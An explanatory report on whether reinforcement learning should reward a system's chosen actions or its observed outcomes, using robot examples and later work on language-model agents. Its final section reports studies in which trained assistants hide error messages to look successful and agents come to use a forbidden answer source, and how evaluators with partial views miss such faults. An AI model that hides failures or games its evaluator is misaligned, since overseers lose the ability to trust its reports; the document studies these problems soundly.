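# Rewarding intended behaviour or observed outcomes when training a learning system

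## What a reward can score: the action chosen or the result observed

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number, called a reward, that rates how it did, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards. The trainer doesn't need to show it the correct behaviour, but does have to decide what the reward rates. The trainer can score the action the machine set out to take, given the situation it was in, or only what happened afterwards.

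A trainer who scores actions must know what the machine sensed, what its commands do and which command was right. Scoring results requires only a sound measure of the result, but it also rewards the machine for good luck and penalises it for bad luck. Engineers who trained small mobile robots in the 1990s had to choose between the two methods for each behaviour they taught, and people who train language models to reason through long problems now face a version of the same choice.

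### A robot that must find a lamp

Suppose a small two-wheeled robot, with one light sensor on its left side and one on its right, has to drive up to a lamp. Every half second it reads each sensor, on a scale from 0 to 100, and sends its motors one of three commands: veer left, go straight or veer right. To veer left, it runs the right wheel faster than the left. Each step moves the robot about 10 cm, and a veer also turns it 30 degrees.

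Suppose the lamp is one metre directly to the robot's left, so the left sensor reads 80 and the right sensor reads 20. If the robot veers left, it ends the step about 2 cm nearer to the lamp. If it goes straight, it ends half a centimetre further away, and if it veers right, 3 cm further away.

The field's standard terms apply to this robot. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the *agent* as a program that makes decisions, or *actions*, which act on an *environment*. After an action, the agent may receive a feedback signal, the *reward*. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule of behaviour chosen to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. Roboticists more often call this a *controller*. A good controller for the lamp robot might be "if the left reading exceeds the right by more than 10, veer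 left", with a matching rule for the other side. The *trainer* is the person who supplies the reward, or a program written by a person to do so.

A robot's motors, wheels and sensors count as part of the environment rather than the agent, because the program cannot change them at will. The program controls which command is sent, but not whether the wheels grip the floor.

Two further terms concern time. Rewards that come later usually count for less, and the *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. The agent tries to maximise the return

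G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward that follows the present action, r₂ the reward after the next one, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after the eleventh action adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return from the first. With γ = 0, each action answers only for the reward that comes straight after it, and training of that sort is *myopic*.

*Credit assignment*, a problem Marvin Minsky raised in 1961, is working out which earlier actions deserve the credit or blame for a later reward. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a toy world in which the agent picks one of two actions at every step. The first pick determines whether the agent reaches the rewarded square, and the later picks also precede the reward but don't affect it. In their survey, they attribute much of the difficulty to feedback that is noisy, late and uninformative about causes, which makes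 it hard to tell a lucky outcome from one that a well-informed decision produced. A trainer who scores actions tries to make that distinction for the agent, while one who scores results leaves the agent to make it.

### Where the reward attaches

One step of the lamp robot's behaviour forms a chain:

lamp position → sensor readings → command → movement → change in distance

Any of these arrows can go wrong on its own. A shadow can fall across a sensor, the controller can pick a bad command, a wheel can slip, or somebody can pick up the lamp. Learning changes only the second arrow, from readings to command; physics and other people determine the rest. The *sensor-to-action mapping* is the set of facts about how readings relate to the world, how commands relate to movements, and therefore which command is right for which reading.

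A trainer can attach a reward at any of the last three links. If the reward is attached at the command, it is a function f(x, u) of the pair of readings x and the command u. For example, when the readings are 80 and 20, it might be +1 for "veer left" and −1 for either of the other commands. The trainer could give this reward before the wheels have turned. Sorting tasks normally work this way. *Robot Learning using Learning Classifier Systems Approach*, an introduction to one family of learning programs, gives the example of a reward of 1.0 for a correct classification and 0.0 for an incorrect one.

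The same text has a different example for robots, in which the reward depends on the result of the action. The robot receives a number for the change in its distance to a recharging source, and the number is larger the closer the robot has moved to the source. If d is the distance before the step and d′ the distance after it, the simplest such reward is d − d′. This gives the lamp robot +2 for veering left, −0.5 for going straight and −3 for veering right. Nobody has to work out which command was right. The measurement can even come from the robot's own sensors. In a classroom exercise from Swarthmore College's *CS91 Building Robots*, the robot has succeeded at seeking the light as soon as the sum of its light sensor readings passes a set maximum. However, a robot that sat still while somebody turned up the lamp would also meet this criterion.

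A reward can also score the movement, which comes between the action chosen and the result observed. *Incremental procedural and sensorimotor learning in cognitive humanoid robots*, a 2023 paper on a robot that learns to look at things, describes a reward of this kind. The robot earns a positive reward if the direction its head moved matches the appearance of a visual stimulus, nothing if it doesn't, and a strong punishment if it loses its balance. The robot also has a "virtual" eye, which is rewarded by the same matching rule but has no penalty for falling over. Because a virtual eye has no motor that can jam, the movement commanded and the movement made are much the same.

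An *intention reward* scores the action the agent chose or planned, given its situation, regardless of the result. An *outcome reward* scores only the measured result. Because motors and wheels belong to the environment, a score for the robot's movement is strictly an outcome reward, though one based on an early result. In practice the distinction is less strict, because a person watching the robot seldom sees the command itself and judges it by the movement, which is the best available sign of it.

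An intention reward still gives the agent less information than supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct response for each example. The reward only rates the response the agent produced. If the lamp robot receives a score of −1 for "veer right", it still has to find out whether it should have veered left or gone straight.

The usual mathematics hides the distinction. Pignatelli and colleagues, like much of the field, write the reward as a function R(s, a) of the state s and the action a, which looks like an intention reward. But an outcome reward fits the same notation once one averages over everything that can happen after action a in state s:

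R(s, a) = E[d − d′ | s, a]

A trainer who scores commands and one who scores distances can therefore write down the same R but give quite different rewards on any single step.

A trainer can score both the action and the result. *Training People to Reward Robots*, a 2025 paper on teaching people to set rewards with a slider, uses a target-reaching task in which the reward is the sum of one term for the robot's state and another for the size of its action, regardless of direction. In one demonstration, the robot reaches the target but uses the largest action, and the correct score is −100, the lowest on the scale. The paper describes this as counterintuitive, understandably, since people who have just watched the robot reach the target want to reward it for getting there.

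### Four cases

In this example, both schemes give +1 for good and −1 for bad, and the lamp is on the robot's left when it takes its readings. The schemes can then agree or disagree in four ways. The table also includes a score for the movement, which shows where any disagreement comes from.

| Case | What happens | Intention reward | Movement score | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, good result | The robot veers left and ends nearer to the lamp | +1 | +1 | +1 |
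| Right action, bad result | The robot commands a left veer, a wheel slips, and it swings right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong action, good result | The robot veers right while somebody carries the lamp round to its right | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong action, bad result | The robot veers right and ends further from the lamp | −1 | −1 | −1 |

On a clean floor with a fixed lamp, every step falls into the first or last row, where the reward has the same sign under either scheme. The choice of scheme can change the sign only in the middle rows.

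A wheel slip can turn the robot the wrong way even when the controller chooses the right action. Given readings of 80 and 20, the controller correctly commands a left veer, which means a faster right wheel. But the right wheel spins on a patch of dust while the left wheel keeps pulling, and the robot turns the wrong way. The intention reward is still +1, while the outcome reward is −1, which makes the robot a little less likely to veer left the next time the light is on its left. If slips are rare, later successes will reverse this effect. If the right wheel slips on every step, the −1 is accurate, because the command to veer left does not take the robot left on that floor. The intention reward is then misleading, since it keeps reinforcing a command that does not work. The same is true for a robot with its motor wires crossed.

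Moving the lamp causes the opposite error. The robot turns away from the light, but someone carries the lamp across in the same half second, so the distance shrinks. An outcome reward therefore rewards a mistake, whereas an intention reward gives −1 because it judges the action by the situation in which the robot chose it.

The movement score matches the outcome reward for the slip and the intention reward for the lamp. A reward is affected by any accident that happens between the command and the point where the reward attaches, but not by accidents after that point. The slip happens before the movement, and the lamp is carried after it.

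One kind of accident happens before all three. Suppose the lamp is on the left, but a white wall on the right reflects so much light that the readings are 20 and 80. A sensible controller veers right, which is the correct command given the readings but the wrong one given where the lamp is. An intention reward in the strict sense gives +1 here, because it judges the action by the information the agent had. A trainer who can see the lamp but not the readings will almost certainly give −1.

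### Robots trained step by step

Real machines much like the lamp robot existed in the 1990s. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, with collaborators at the Politecnico di Milano, trained small mobile robots by reward and punishment. They called the method *robot shaping*, after the term in experimental psychology for training animals incrementally. *Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi's (1999) review of their 1998 book *Robot Shaping*, describes robots with motorised wheels, bumpers, directional sonar, and photo-sensors that averaged the light over a broad field, generally 180 degrees. The controller ran on a desktop computer, linked to the robot by modem or cable. The robots learned to follow lights, to run home when they heard a noise, to gather "food", and to hunt for a light hidden behind an obstacle.

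Their controllers were *classifier systems*, sets of if-then rules that each have a strength. A rule whose condition matches the incoming message proposes its action. When proposals conflict, the stronger rule usually wins. A reward strengthens the rules that caused the latest action, and a punishment weakens them. Part of the change passes back to the rules that had triggered those rules. A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on breeding, makes new rules from the strong ones.

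The rewards came from separate software, the *reinforcement program*, which took the place of a human trainer. According to Shalizi, this program gave the robot small rewards and punishments at every step. Rewarding only the overall correctness of the behaviour would have been more elegant, but late rewards raise the credit-assignment problem, which Dorigo and Colombetti could not solve: the rules responsible may have fired long before the reward arrives.

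Dorigo and Colombetti also divide complex behaviour into parts. A robot meant to chase lights but hide from loud noises can learn to chase in one module, to hide in a second, and to give hiding priority in a third. Each module needs its own reward scheme. Their 1994 article, which shares its main title with the book, reports the best results when both the agent's architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the target behaviour. The drawback, in Shalizi's account, is that whoever writes the reinforcement program must know something about how the robot produces the behaviour.

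In *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, Dorigo (1995) reports that the method worked on a small real robot, which learned to approach a light source under several conditions of noise and damage. Accounts differ on how well results from simulated robots carry over to real ones. The 1994 article found that they carried over smoothly, but Shalizi's impression from the book was that simulated robots learned better.

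*Incremental Robot Shaping*, a later paper by Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues including Dorigo and Colombetti, describes training a Khepera, a small round robot, to keep clear of walls. The robot had eight infrared proximity sensors, whose activation rises as an object comes near, and it chose among four actions: forward, backward, left and right. After each action, which lasted a tenth of a second, the reinforcement program gave +1 if the sensors' activation had gone down and −1 if it had gone up. This is an outcome reward, because it depended on whether the wall was now further away, not on whether turning left was a sensible response to a wall on the right.

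After a score of +1, the learning rule made the same command more likely for the same readings. After −1, it made the opposite command more likely, on the assumption that the opposite of a bad command was correct. If a wheel slipped just once, a lamp robot with this rule would learn to turn right when the light is on its left. On the module's performance scale, 0.6 meant good obstacle avoidance, and only a robot driving forward in an arena with no obstacles could have reached 1.0. Even a well-driven robot keeps coming up to walls in a pen of 40 by 60 cm, and if results are scored, it receives a negative score each time.

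Urzelai and colleagues used a second score to choose among whole controllers, and this one mixes the two ends of the chain. At every action a controller earned

Φ = ΔV × (1 − i), with ΔV = |v_left + v_right| / (2 v_max)

where v_left and v_right are the speeds of the two wheels, v_max is their top speed, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. The first factor rewards wheels that turn fast in the same direction. The second rewards distance from walls. A robot whose wheels spun in place on a slick floor would still collect the first factor in full.

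### Three meanings of "intended"

"Rewarding what the robot intended" can mean three things, and arguments about reward go astray when people slide from one to another.

"Intended" can mean the command that the agent issued. The lamp robot intended to go left in the sense that it sent "veer left" to its motors, even if the floor made it move differently. Intention in this sense is a line in the robot's log and implies nothing about an inner life. An observer cannot always tell what the command was, or why the agent issued it. Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) studied agents whose right move depends on an internal state as well as on present sensor readings. If the lamp robot must visit one lamp and then another, whether it should turn away from the first depends on whether it has already registered its visit. Colombetti and Dorigo called such situations ambiguous, because the trainer cannot judge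 the move from the agent's visible behaviour alone. One remedy was to let the agent signal to the trainer. Another was to teach the coordination in a simpler setting without the ambiguity and then transfer it.

The action scored can also be a plan that the agent has announced but not yet carried out. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, built a training system that lets people score such plans. They had noticed that people often react to what a learner seems about to do, as when an owner shouts at a dog that is moving towards a steak. Their humanoid robot, Nexi, spoke the name of its next planned action, such as "left" or "right", while still performing the current one. The trainer had two buttons to approve or disapprove of the current behaviour and two for the announced plan. The system paired each announced action with the state it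 predicted for the time of that action, and added the score to the same training data as the ordinary feedback. The appeal of this method is that a robot can learn to avoid a disastrous action without first taking it. The paper describes a prototype and leaves the comparison with ordinary feedback to later experiments, so it does not establish how much the method helps.

Finally, "intended behaviour" often means the behaviour that the trainer wants. In this sense, every reward, including an outcome reward, is meant to produce intended behaviour and can fail to do so. A trainer who rewards a robot for reducing its distance to a lamp may get one that rams the lamp, when the trainer wanted it to stop a hand's breadth short. Urzelai and colleagues insist on distinguishing two failures when assessing a trained robot: it may not have learned what it was taught, or it may have learned well but been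 taught the wrong thing.

From here on, the *intended action* is the command the agent chose, given the readings it had. A score for an announced plan is also an intention reward, and this report uses the words "announced plan" whenever it refers to one. The *target behaviour* is what the trainer wants.

### Frequency, delay and process supervision

Intention rewards and outcome rewards can each be frequent or rare, although people often describe intention rewards as frequent and outcome rewards as rare. The Khepera received an outcome reward ten times a second. The lamp robot could receive an outcome reward either after every step, by having its distance measured, or only once, on arrival. A trainer who spot-checks one command in fifty gives a rare intention reward.

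How often a reward is given does matter in its own right. *SpikeCredit* (2026), a paper on learning from sparse rewards, notes that many different step-by-step accounts fit the same final outcome, so the outcome cannot show which steps helped. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, a 2023 paper on memory and credit assignment, measures this difficulty by *credit assignment length*, the smallest number of steps n after which the action that the policy rates highest has earned strictly more reward than any alternative. The lamp robot's distance from the lamp can be scored after every step or only on arrival. If the robot receives d − d′ after each step, "veer left" is ahead at once, and n = 1. If it receives a reward only on reaching the lamp, and the quickest route takes eleven steps, a good first move earns nothing extra until the eleventh step, and n = 11.

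When a reward arrives is separate from what it scores, though in many experiments the two go together. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) combined two sources of reward in Q-learning, a method that estimates how good each action is in each state. One was a trainer who scored the action and could judge at once how useful it was as preparation for the goal. The other scored the result, with a delayed reward that came only when the agent reached a particular state. But a result can also be scored immediately, as when the reward depends on a distance measured after each step. And an action can be scored late. A trainer may watch the robot swing right, check the log, find that the command was "veer left", and give +1. The trainer has already seen the result, but the reward is still for the action. Some lag is normal with human trainers, and the system that Knox and colleagues built allows for it by spreading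 each human reward over a window of recent actions.

The third look-alike comes from language models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. Under *process supervision* the model gets feedback on each step, and under *outcome supervision* only on the whole or its final result. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define the difference as one of temporal resolution, meaning that the reward function is the same but the trainer reveals it in more or less detail. Let r*(s, a) be the true reward for taking action a in state s. Under process supervision the trainer reveals r* at every step, and under outcome supervision only the total R, the sum of r* over the whole run.

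Their main theorem shows that learning from the total reward of each run is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the length of the run, provided the recorded runs cover the situations and actions that the new policy will favour. Given enough recorded runs, one can fit a step-by-step reward function whose sums match the observed totals, then train on the fitted values as if a trainer had supplied them. The error in judging a policy shrinks with the square root of the number of runs and grows with the number of steps per run to the power 3/2.

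For the lamp robot, this definition does not depend on whether the trainer rewards intended behaviour or observed outcomes. The trainer can score results by telling the robot the distance gained at each step, which is process supervision, or only the total distance at the end, which is outcome supervision. The trainer can also score actions by marking each command right or wrong. Revealing every mark is then process supervision, and revealing only the number of right commands at the end is outcome supervision.

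The two divisions tend to coincide for language models, since feedback on steps usually asks whether each step is correct, while feedback on the outcome may look only at the final answer. Jia and colleagues count it as an advantage of process supervision that it can correct a model that makes a mistake midway and still reaches the right answer. This is a wrong action with a good result, like the lamp carried to the robot's side. But if R is the sum of the step rewards, as in their formal definition, a faulty step that scores badly also lowers the total, so outcome supervision penalises the run too. The advantage they describe comes from judging the steps instead of the answer, and does not depend on how often the trainer reports the judgement.

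## What the trainer must know about sensors and actions

A trainer who scores the lamp robot's distance from the lamp needs only a tape measure, while one who scores its commands has to know which command is right for each pair of readings. This is the main practical argument for outcome rewards, and it matters most when the robot isn't built quite the way its trainer thinks.

### Three ways to score the same step

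Let w be the lamp's position relative to the robot. The sensors turn it into a pair of readings, x = S(w), and the motors turn a command u into a movement, m = A(u). For each lamp position there is a right movement, m*(w), which takes the robot towards the lamp. A trainer who marks commands from the robot's log sees only x and u. That trainer has to work back from the readings to the lamp, decide on the movement, and then find the command that produces it:

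u*(x) = A⁻¹(m*(S⁻¹(x)))

The trainer must know S, m* and A to do this, and a mistake about any of them can make the scores wrong. Few trainers measure S and A. Most take them from the wiring diagram and the motor's data sheet, or assume that the wire labelled "left" comes from the left sensor.

A trainer who watches from across the room sees the lamp and the turn directly, and so needs to know only m*, not S or A. If the trainer has a distance measurement, m* is unnecessary too.

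| What the trainer scores | What the trainer must observe | What the trainer must know |
|---|---|---|
| The command, read from the log | Readings and command | How readings relate to the lamp's position, what each command does, and which movement is right |
| The visible movement | Lamp and robot | Which movement is right |
| The change in distance | Distance before and after the step | That a shorter distance is what the trainer wants |

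Mixtures are possible. A trainer who looks at the lamp but reads the command from the log needs A and m* but not S.

The schemes also differ in how many judgements they require. If the lamp robot's readings are whole numbers, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs, and a trainer who scores commands needs the right answer for every pair that comes up. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) call this a burden of communication in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. Under myopic training, the trainer has to convey what is correct in every context, such as going left at a certain corner. With an algorithm that takes later rewards into account, the trainer could instead convey the correct outcome, such as reaching a goal.

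Urzelai and colleagues favoured reinforcement learning for robots partly because a reinforcement program only has to produce one number that rates the behaviour. They regard that program as a high-level specification, which learning translates into a working controller. Learning can also account for details of the robot and its surroundings that nobody modelled and that the designer may not know about.

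The reinforcement program also doesn't need to fit the controller's internal workings. Shalizi points out that the same program would in principle work for classifier systems, neural networks or hidden Markov models. He allows one exception, for robots that learn sequences of behaviour using an internal state, because the program may have to take that state into account.

### Crossed sensor wires

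Suppose whoever assembled the lamp robot swapped the two sensor wires. The lamp is again one metre to the robot's left, so more light falls on the left sensor, but the controller receives 20 as its left reading and 80 as its right.

A trainer who scores commands from the log and assumes the wiring is correct concludes that the lamp is on the right. The trainer gives "veer right" +1 and the other two commands −1. The robot learns this easily because the scores are consistent. After three right veers, the lamp is 121 cm away and almost directly behind the robot. The two readings are then about equal, so the trainer gives "go straight" +1, and the robot drives away from the lamp even though every decision in the log looks correct.

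A trainer who watches the robot gives +1 when it turns towards the lamp, which happens when the controller responds to readings of 20 on the left and 80 on the right with "veer left". The robot therefore learns to veer left when the right reading is higher, an inverted rule that is correct for this robot. Scoring the distance to the lamp leads to the same rule, because "veer left" still brings the robot 2 cm closer and "veer right" still takes it 3 cm further away. Neither trainer needs to know that the wires are swapped. Even a reward based on the robot's own sensors can work despite the swap if it uses the sum of the two readings, because 20 + 80 and 80 + 20 are equal.

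### A motor that pulls to one side

A badly calibrated motor does less harm. Suppose the sensors are fine, but every command turns the robot 20 degrees further right than it should. "Veer left" then turns it only 10 degrees left, "go straight" turns it 20 degrees right, and "veer right" turns it 50 degrees right.

When the lamp is directly ahead, the trainer who scores commands gives +1 for "go straight", and the robot swings 20 degrees off course. At the next step the left sensor's reading is higher, and the trainer gives +1 for "veer left", which corrects half of the error. A second left veer corrects the rest. The robot weaves but reaches the lamp, because its sensors register each error and its learned rule still corrects in the right direction.

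The other two schemes can teach it to compensate, so that it sends "veer left" when the lamp is straight ahead. However, the distance measurement barely distinguishes the two commands. Over one step from a metre away, "veer left" brings the robot 9.96 cm closer and "go straight" 9.83 cm, a difference of little more than a millimetre. The difference in direction is much easier for an observer to see, since "veer left" leaves the robot pointing 10 degrees off and "go straight" leaves it 20 degrees off.

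If the pull to the right were more than 30 degrees, no command would turn the robot left, so no reward could teach it to turn left. A trainer who rewarded the eventual result could still teach it to reach a lamp on its left by circling to the right. Scoring its distance from the lamp after each step, with no weight on later steps, would not teach this, because the first part of the circle takes the robot away from the lamp.

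Crossed motor wires are as bad for command scoring as crossed sensor wires, for the same reason. If both pairs are crossed, the faults cancel out. The command trainer rewards "veer right" for readings of 20 and 80, but the motors turn the robot left, so it drives to the lamp.

A dead sensor is different because information is missing. With the left sensor stuck at 0, the right reading is always higher, so a trainer who scores commands teaches the robot to circle to the right. A trainer who rewards outcomes can teach it that a low reading from the right sensor often means the lamp is on the left. But a reading of 20 could come from a lamp on the left or a distant lamp straight ahead, and no trainer can teach the robot to respond differently to situations that give it identical readings.

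| Fault | Scoring commands, assuming no fault | Scoring visible movement | Scoring distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor wires crossed | Fails: robot turns away | Works | Works |
| Motor pulls 20 degrees right | Robot weaves but arrives | Works | Works, with a weak signal |
| Motor wires crossed | Fails: robot turns away | Works | Works |
| Both pairs of wires crossed | Works by luck | Works | Works |
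| Left sensor dead | Fails: robot circles | Works in part | Works in part |
| Gauge measures the distance to the lamp's reflection | Works | Works | Fails: robot heads for the reflection |

If the wires get swapped after training, the robot recovers only if it is still learning. Urzelai and colleagues built an architecture in which a module starts learning again whenever its performance drops below a set level, such as 90% positive rewards. A score based on distance would restart learning, because it would drop as soon as the robot began turning away from the lamp. But a score based on the log would stay at 100%, since the controller would still be following the rule its trainer approved, and the module would never start learning again.

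### Damage in the robot-shaping experiments

Dorigo and Colombetti's robots provide some evidence that training copes with hardware faults in practice. Real components never work quite as they should, but according to Shalizi, the learning procedure adapted to their quirks. It also adapted, "with success, if not perhaps aplomb", to what the experimenters called lesions, some of them fairly drastic mutilations of the robot. Dorigo's light-seeking AutonoMouse was among the robots lesioned. The method worked on commercial machines, including an industrial manipulator arm, as well as on robots the team had built.

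A robot can adapt in this way only if the reward depends on something beyond the damaged part. If the reinforcement program had scored commands by the undamaged robot's wiring, it would have kept rewarding commands that no longer worked. Shalizi's account supports the claim that the damaged robots adapted, but it gives no figures for estimating how well.

In more recent work, Jean-Baptiste Mouret, a roboticist at the French research institute Inria, reports that a damaged walking robot took less than two minutes and about a dozen trials to find a gait that compensated for the damage. It did so in all five damage conditions his team tested. The learning algorithm ran on the damaged robot but drew on a simulation of the intact one. So an out-of-date account of what commands do can still be useful, as long as it only suggests what to try and doesn't determine what gets rewarded.

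### Nexi and the lost artifact

A trainer who scores visible movement doesn't need to know the robot's wiring, but still needs to know some things about what the robot senses. In a 2013 study, Knox and colleagues trained Nexi, the same humanoid robot that announced its plans, using only a person's approval and disapproval. They recorded why training failed as well as when it worked.

The robot Nexi's task was to move in relation to a "training artifact", an object that the trainer could carry around the room. An infrared motion-capture system located the robot and the artifact, and the learning program received the artifact's distance from the robot in metres and its angle from the robot in radians. The program chose among four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. A third button switched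 learning on and off, and a fourth stopped the robot.

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats each press as a complete judgement of what the robot has just done. The program predicts the score each action would get in the present situation and takes the action with the highest prediction, so the training is myopic. Each prediction averages the scores from the most similar past situations where the robot took that action, using about √n of them when there are n examples. With 25 examples it averages five, so one mistaken press can shift the prediction by at most 0.4. The program also shrinks the scores of less similar examples towards zero, so that a few early punishments don't stop the robot from trying an action again.

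The first author taught Nexi five behaviours, and was the only trainer.

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the artifact, approach it and stop just short of it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until facing the opposite direction, never moving forward | 5.9 | 7.9 |
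| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the artifact is near its front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if an artifact behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Turns lasted 2.5 seconds and the other two actions 1.5 seconds, so 4.7 minutes of active training covered roughly 110 to 190 actions. The program was the same for all five behaviours, and only the trainer's scores and the way the trainer moved the artifact changed.

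Some sessions also failed, nearly all because the trainer was wrong about which situation the robot had registered or which action it was taking. The most common cause was that the artifact had moved out of the cameras' range. The program then kept the last position it had recorded, while the trainer, who could still see the artifact, went on scoring the robot's movements by where the artifact really was. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the system couldn't locate the artifact.

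Crossed wires don't ruin training because a lamp on the left always produces the same wrong readings, and the robot can learn what they mean. With a frozen position, however, training fails because an artifact on the left and one on the right produce the same record. The trainer rewards a left turn in one case and punishes it in the other, but the program stores both scores under the same distance and angle. Measuring the result wouldn't have helped, because even a correct reward for moving closer would have been stored under the wrong situation.

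The second cause was timing. Nexi took a while to accelerate when it changed actions, so the program registered a turn before the trainer could see it. A trainer who pressed a button during that gap was scoring the previous movement, but the program could credit the score to the new one. TAMER allows for slow reactions by applying each press to what happened between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier, which may not reach back far enough when the movement also starts late. Knox and colleagues made each action last long enough for the trainer to see it and respond. They also had the robot repeat its previous action when several actions had equal predictions, so early in training it changed actions less often and fewer presses were ambiguous.

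The first behaviour, "go to", succeeded early. The tracking problem then blocked further progress until the team added the alarm, after which the other four behaviours succeeded in consecutive sessions. The alarm can't be credited with the whole drop in training time, because by then the trainer also had half a day's more experience and had switched to a training strategy that seemed to work better. The only trainer had helped to design the system, so the results don't show how a newcomer would do. The diagnosis of the failures is more persuasive than the training times, because the team could identify what had gone wrong in the sessions.

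An alarm gives the trainer more information about what the robot senses. Another option is to show the trainer only what the robot senses. Knox and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Crick and others that tried this with demonstrations instead of rewards. One group of people drove a robot while watching a video feed of its surroundings, and another saw only what the robot could perceive. The restricted group did worse at the task, but robots that learned from their examples performed better. A likely explanation is that people with the video feed reacted to things absent from the robot's data, so their examples contained different actions for what looked to the robot like the same situation. The same problem could arise when a trainer scores actions, as in the white-wall example, where the trainer punishes a robot for acting on the only readings it has.

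### When the trainer sees only part of the result

Outcome reward avoids these problems by relying on a measurement, so it is only as good as the measurement. A gauge can measure the distance to a reflection instead of the intended object. A person can misinterpret what happens on a screen, as evaluators did with the movement of a simulated robot hand in a 2017 experiment. The trainer may also see an accurate but incomplete picture of the result. This has become important for AI systems that do long tasks on a computer, where much of what they change is out of the user's sight.

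In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when such a system is trained on the judgement of someone with an incomplete view. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of runs and a program fits a reward to their choices. The usual theory assumes the evaluator sees everything. In their version, the evaluator sees only some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief.

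One of their examples is an assistant that installs graphics software while the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can run the installation normally, run it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so only failures make a difference. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a failed installation is worth −4, a failed installation with hidden errors −5, and a skipped one 0. If the log contains no message about the software, the evaluator believes with probability p that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise that it skipped the installation. A visible failure then scores −4, and a hidden one scores

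p × (−5) + (1 − p) × 0 = −5p

Hiding errors looks better whenever p is below 0.8, so an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure only half the time trains the assistant to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version and found that the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

One failure is *deceptive inflation*, in which the system raises its apparent performance by making the evaluator overestimate it more. Another is *overjustification*, in which the system sacrifices real performance to avoid being underestimated. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the evaluator doesn't want, because a sceptical evaluator would assume from a short log that it had skipped the work.

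Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't the one that is best, provided the same events always produce the same observations. The argument is short. Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs its return as the evaluator judges it. Let E⁺ be the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, so that

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

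Compared with the truly best policy, the best-looking one has a higher J_obs and a lower J. This makes J_obs − J larger, and E⁺ − E⁻ is equal to it, so either E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification. Training on appearances is enough to produce at least one of them, even if the system has no wish to deceive.

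One remedy is to account for the evaluator's limited view when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases where ordinary training had chosen the wrong behaviour. It corrected three, though they consider one of those successes luck. The fourth failed because the feedback didn't contain the missing information. If a success looks the same to the evaluator with and without suppressed errors, no number of comparisons can show how differently the evaluator would value the two. The method also requires knowing what the evaluator believes, which is the subject of a follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). In effect, the designer must know how events map to the trainer's beliefs instead of how readings map to commands.

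The problem seems to extend beyond toy examples. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on task success alone. Use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% of question-answering runs to over 99%.

How much an evaluator misses depends on what it is shown. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this with a language model as the evaluator and a simulated customer-support desk, where a script handled refund requests correctly. Mohammadi then inserted a single fault into copies of the correct runs. In 75 of the faulty runs, the desk refunded the wrong amount or paid a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible for that sum, but the reply to the customer was unchanged. An evaluator shown only the request and the reply flagged 73% of these runs, but it flagged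 the correct originals just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 75 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

The test exaggerates how well such faults stay hidden, because its script kept the original reply even after changing the refund. A real agent that Mohammadi also ran stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. Even the evaluator that checked every step missed most of the promises that Mohammadi had added to the reply without any support in the run.

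People have similar trouble. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review finished runs that contained errors. Their checks succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. The participants chose how to check, so part of that success may come from more careful people checking more. But some errors were impossible to find from the output alone, however careful the reviewer. A diagram of the agent's steps improved both understanding and error detection. Showing more doesn't always help, though. In earlier work that Wu and colleagues cite, developers found raw logs too long-winded to help them diagnose faults.

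For tasks like issuing refunds, scoring results is not much simpler than scoring actions. To check whether a refund was correct, the evaluator has to look up what the customer was owed and what the agent paid, which is much of what a trainer would need to know to score the agent's actions. The lamp robot's trainer avoids this problem only because distance is easy to measure and captures nearly everything that matters about the task.

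A trainer who can see the whole result may still need more information to judge it. An agent that analyses data makes choices that its instructions don't settle, and the result may be valid but unsuited to what the user wanted. In a study of 48 people, *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) found that users rarely thought of the alternatives on their own, and were less likely to rely on the AI uncritically when a diagram showed them the paths it had not taken. Some consequences of a result also appear only later. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes evaluators who cannot see what the system did from those who mispredict its consequences. A user may see everything in a conversation, rate the advice highly, and find out only after acting on it that it was bad.

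## Luck, error and delay: how much each reward teaches per trial

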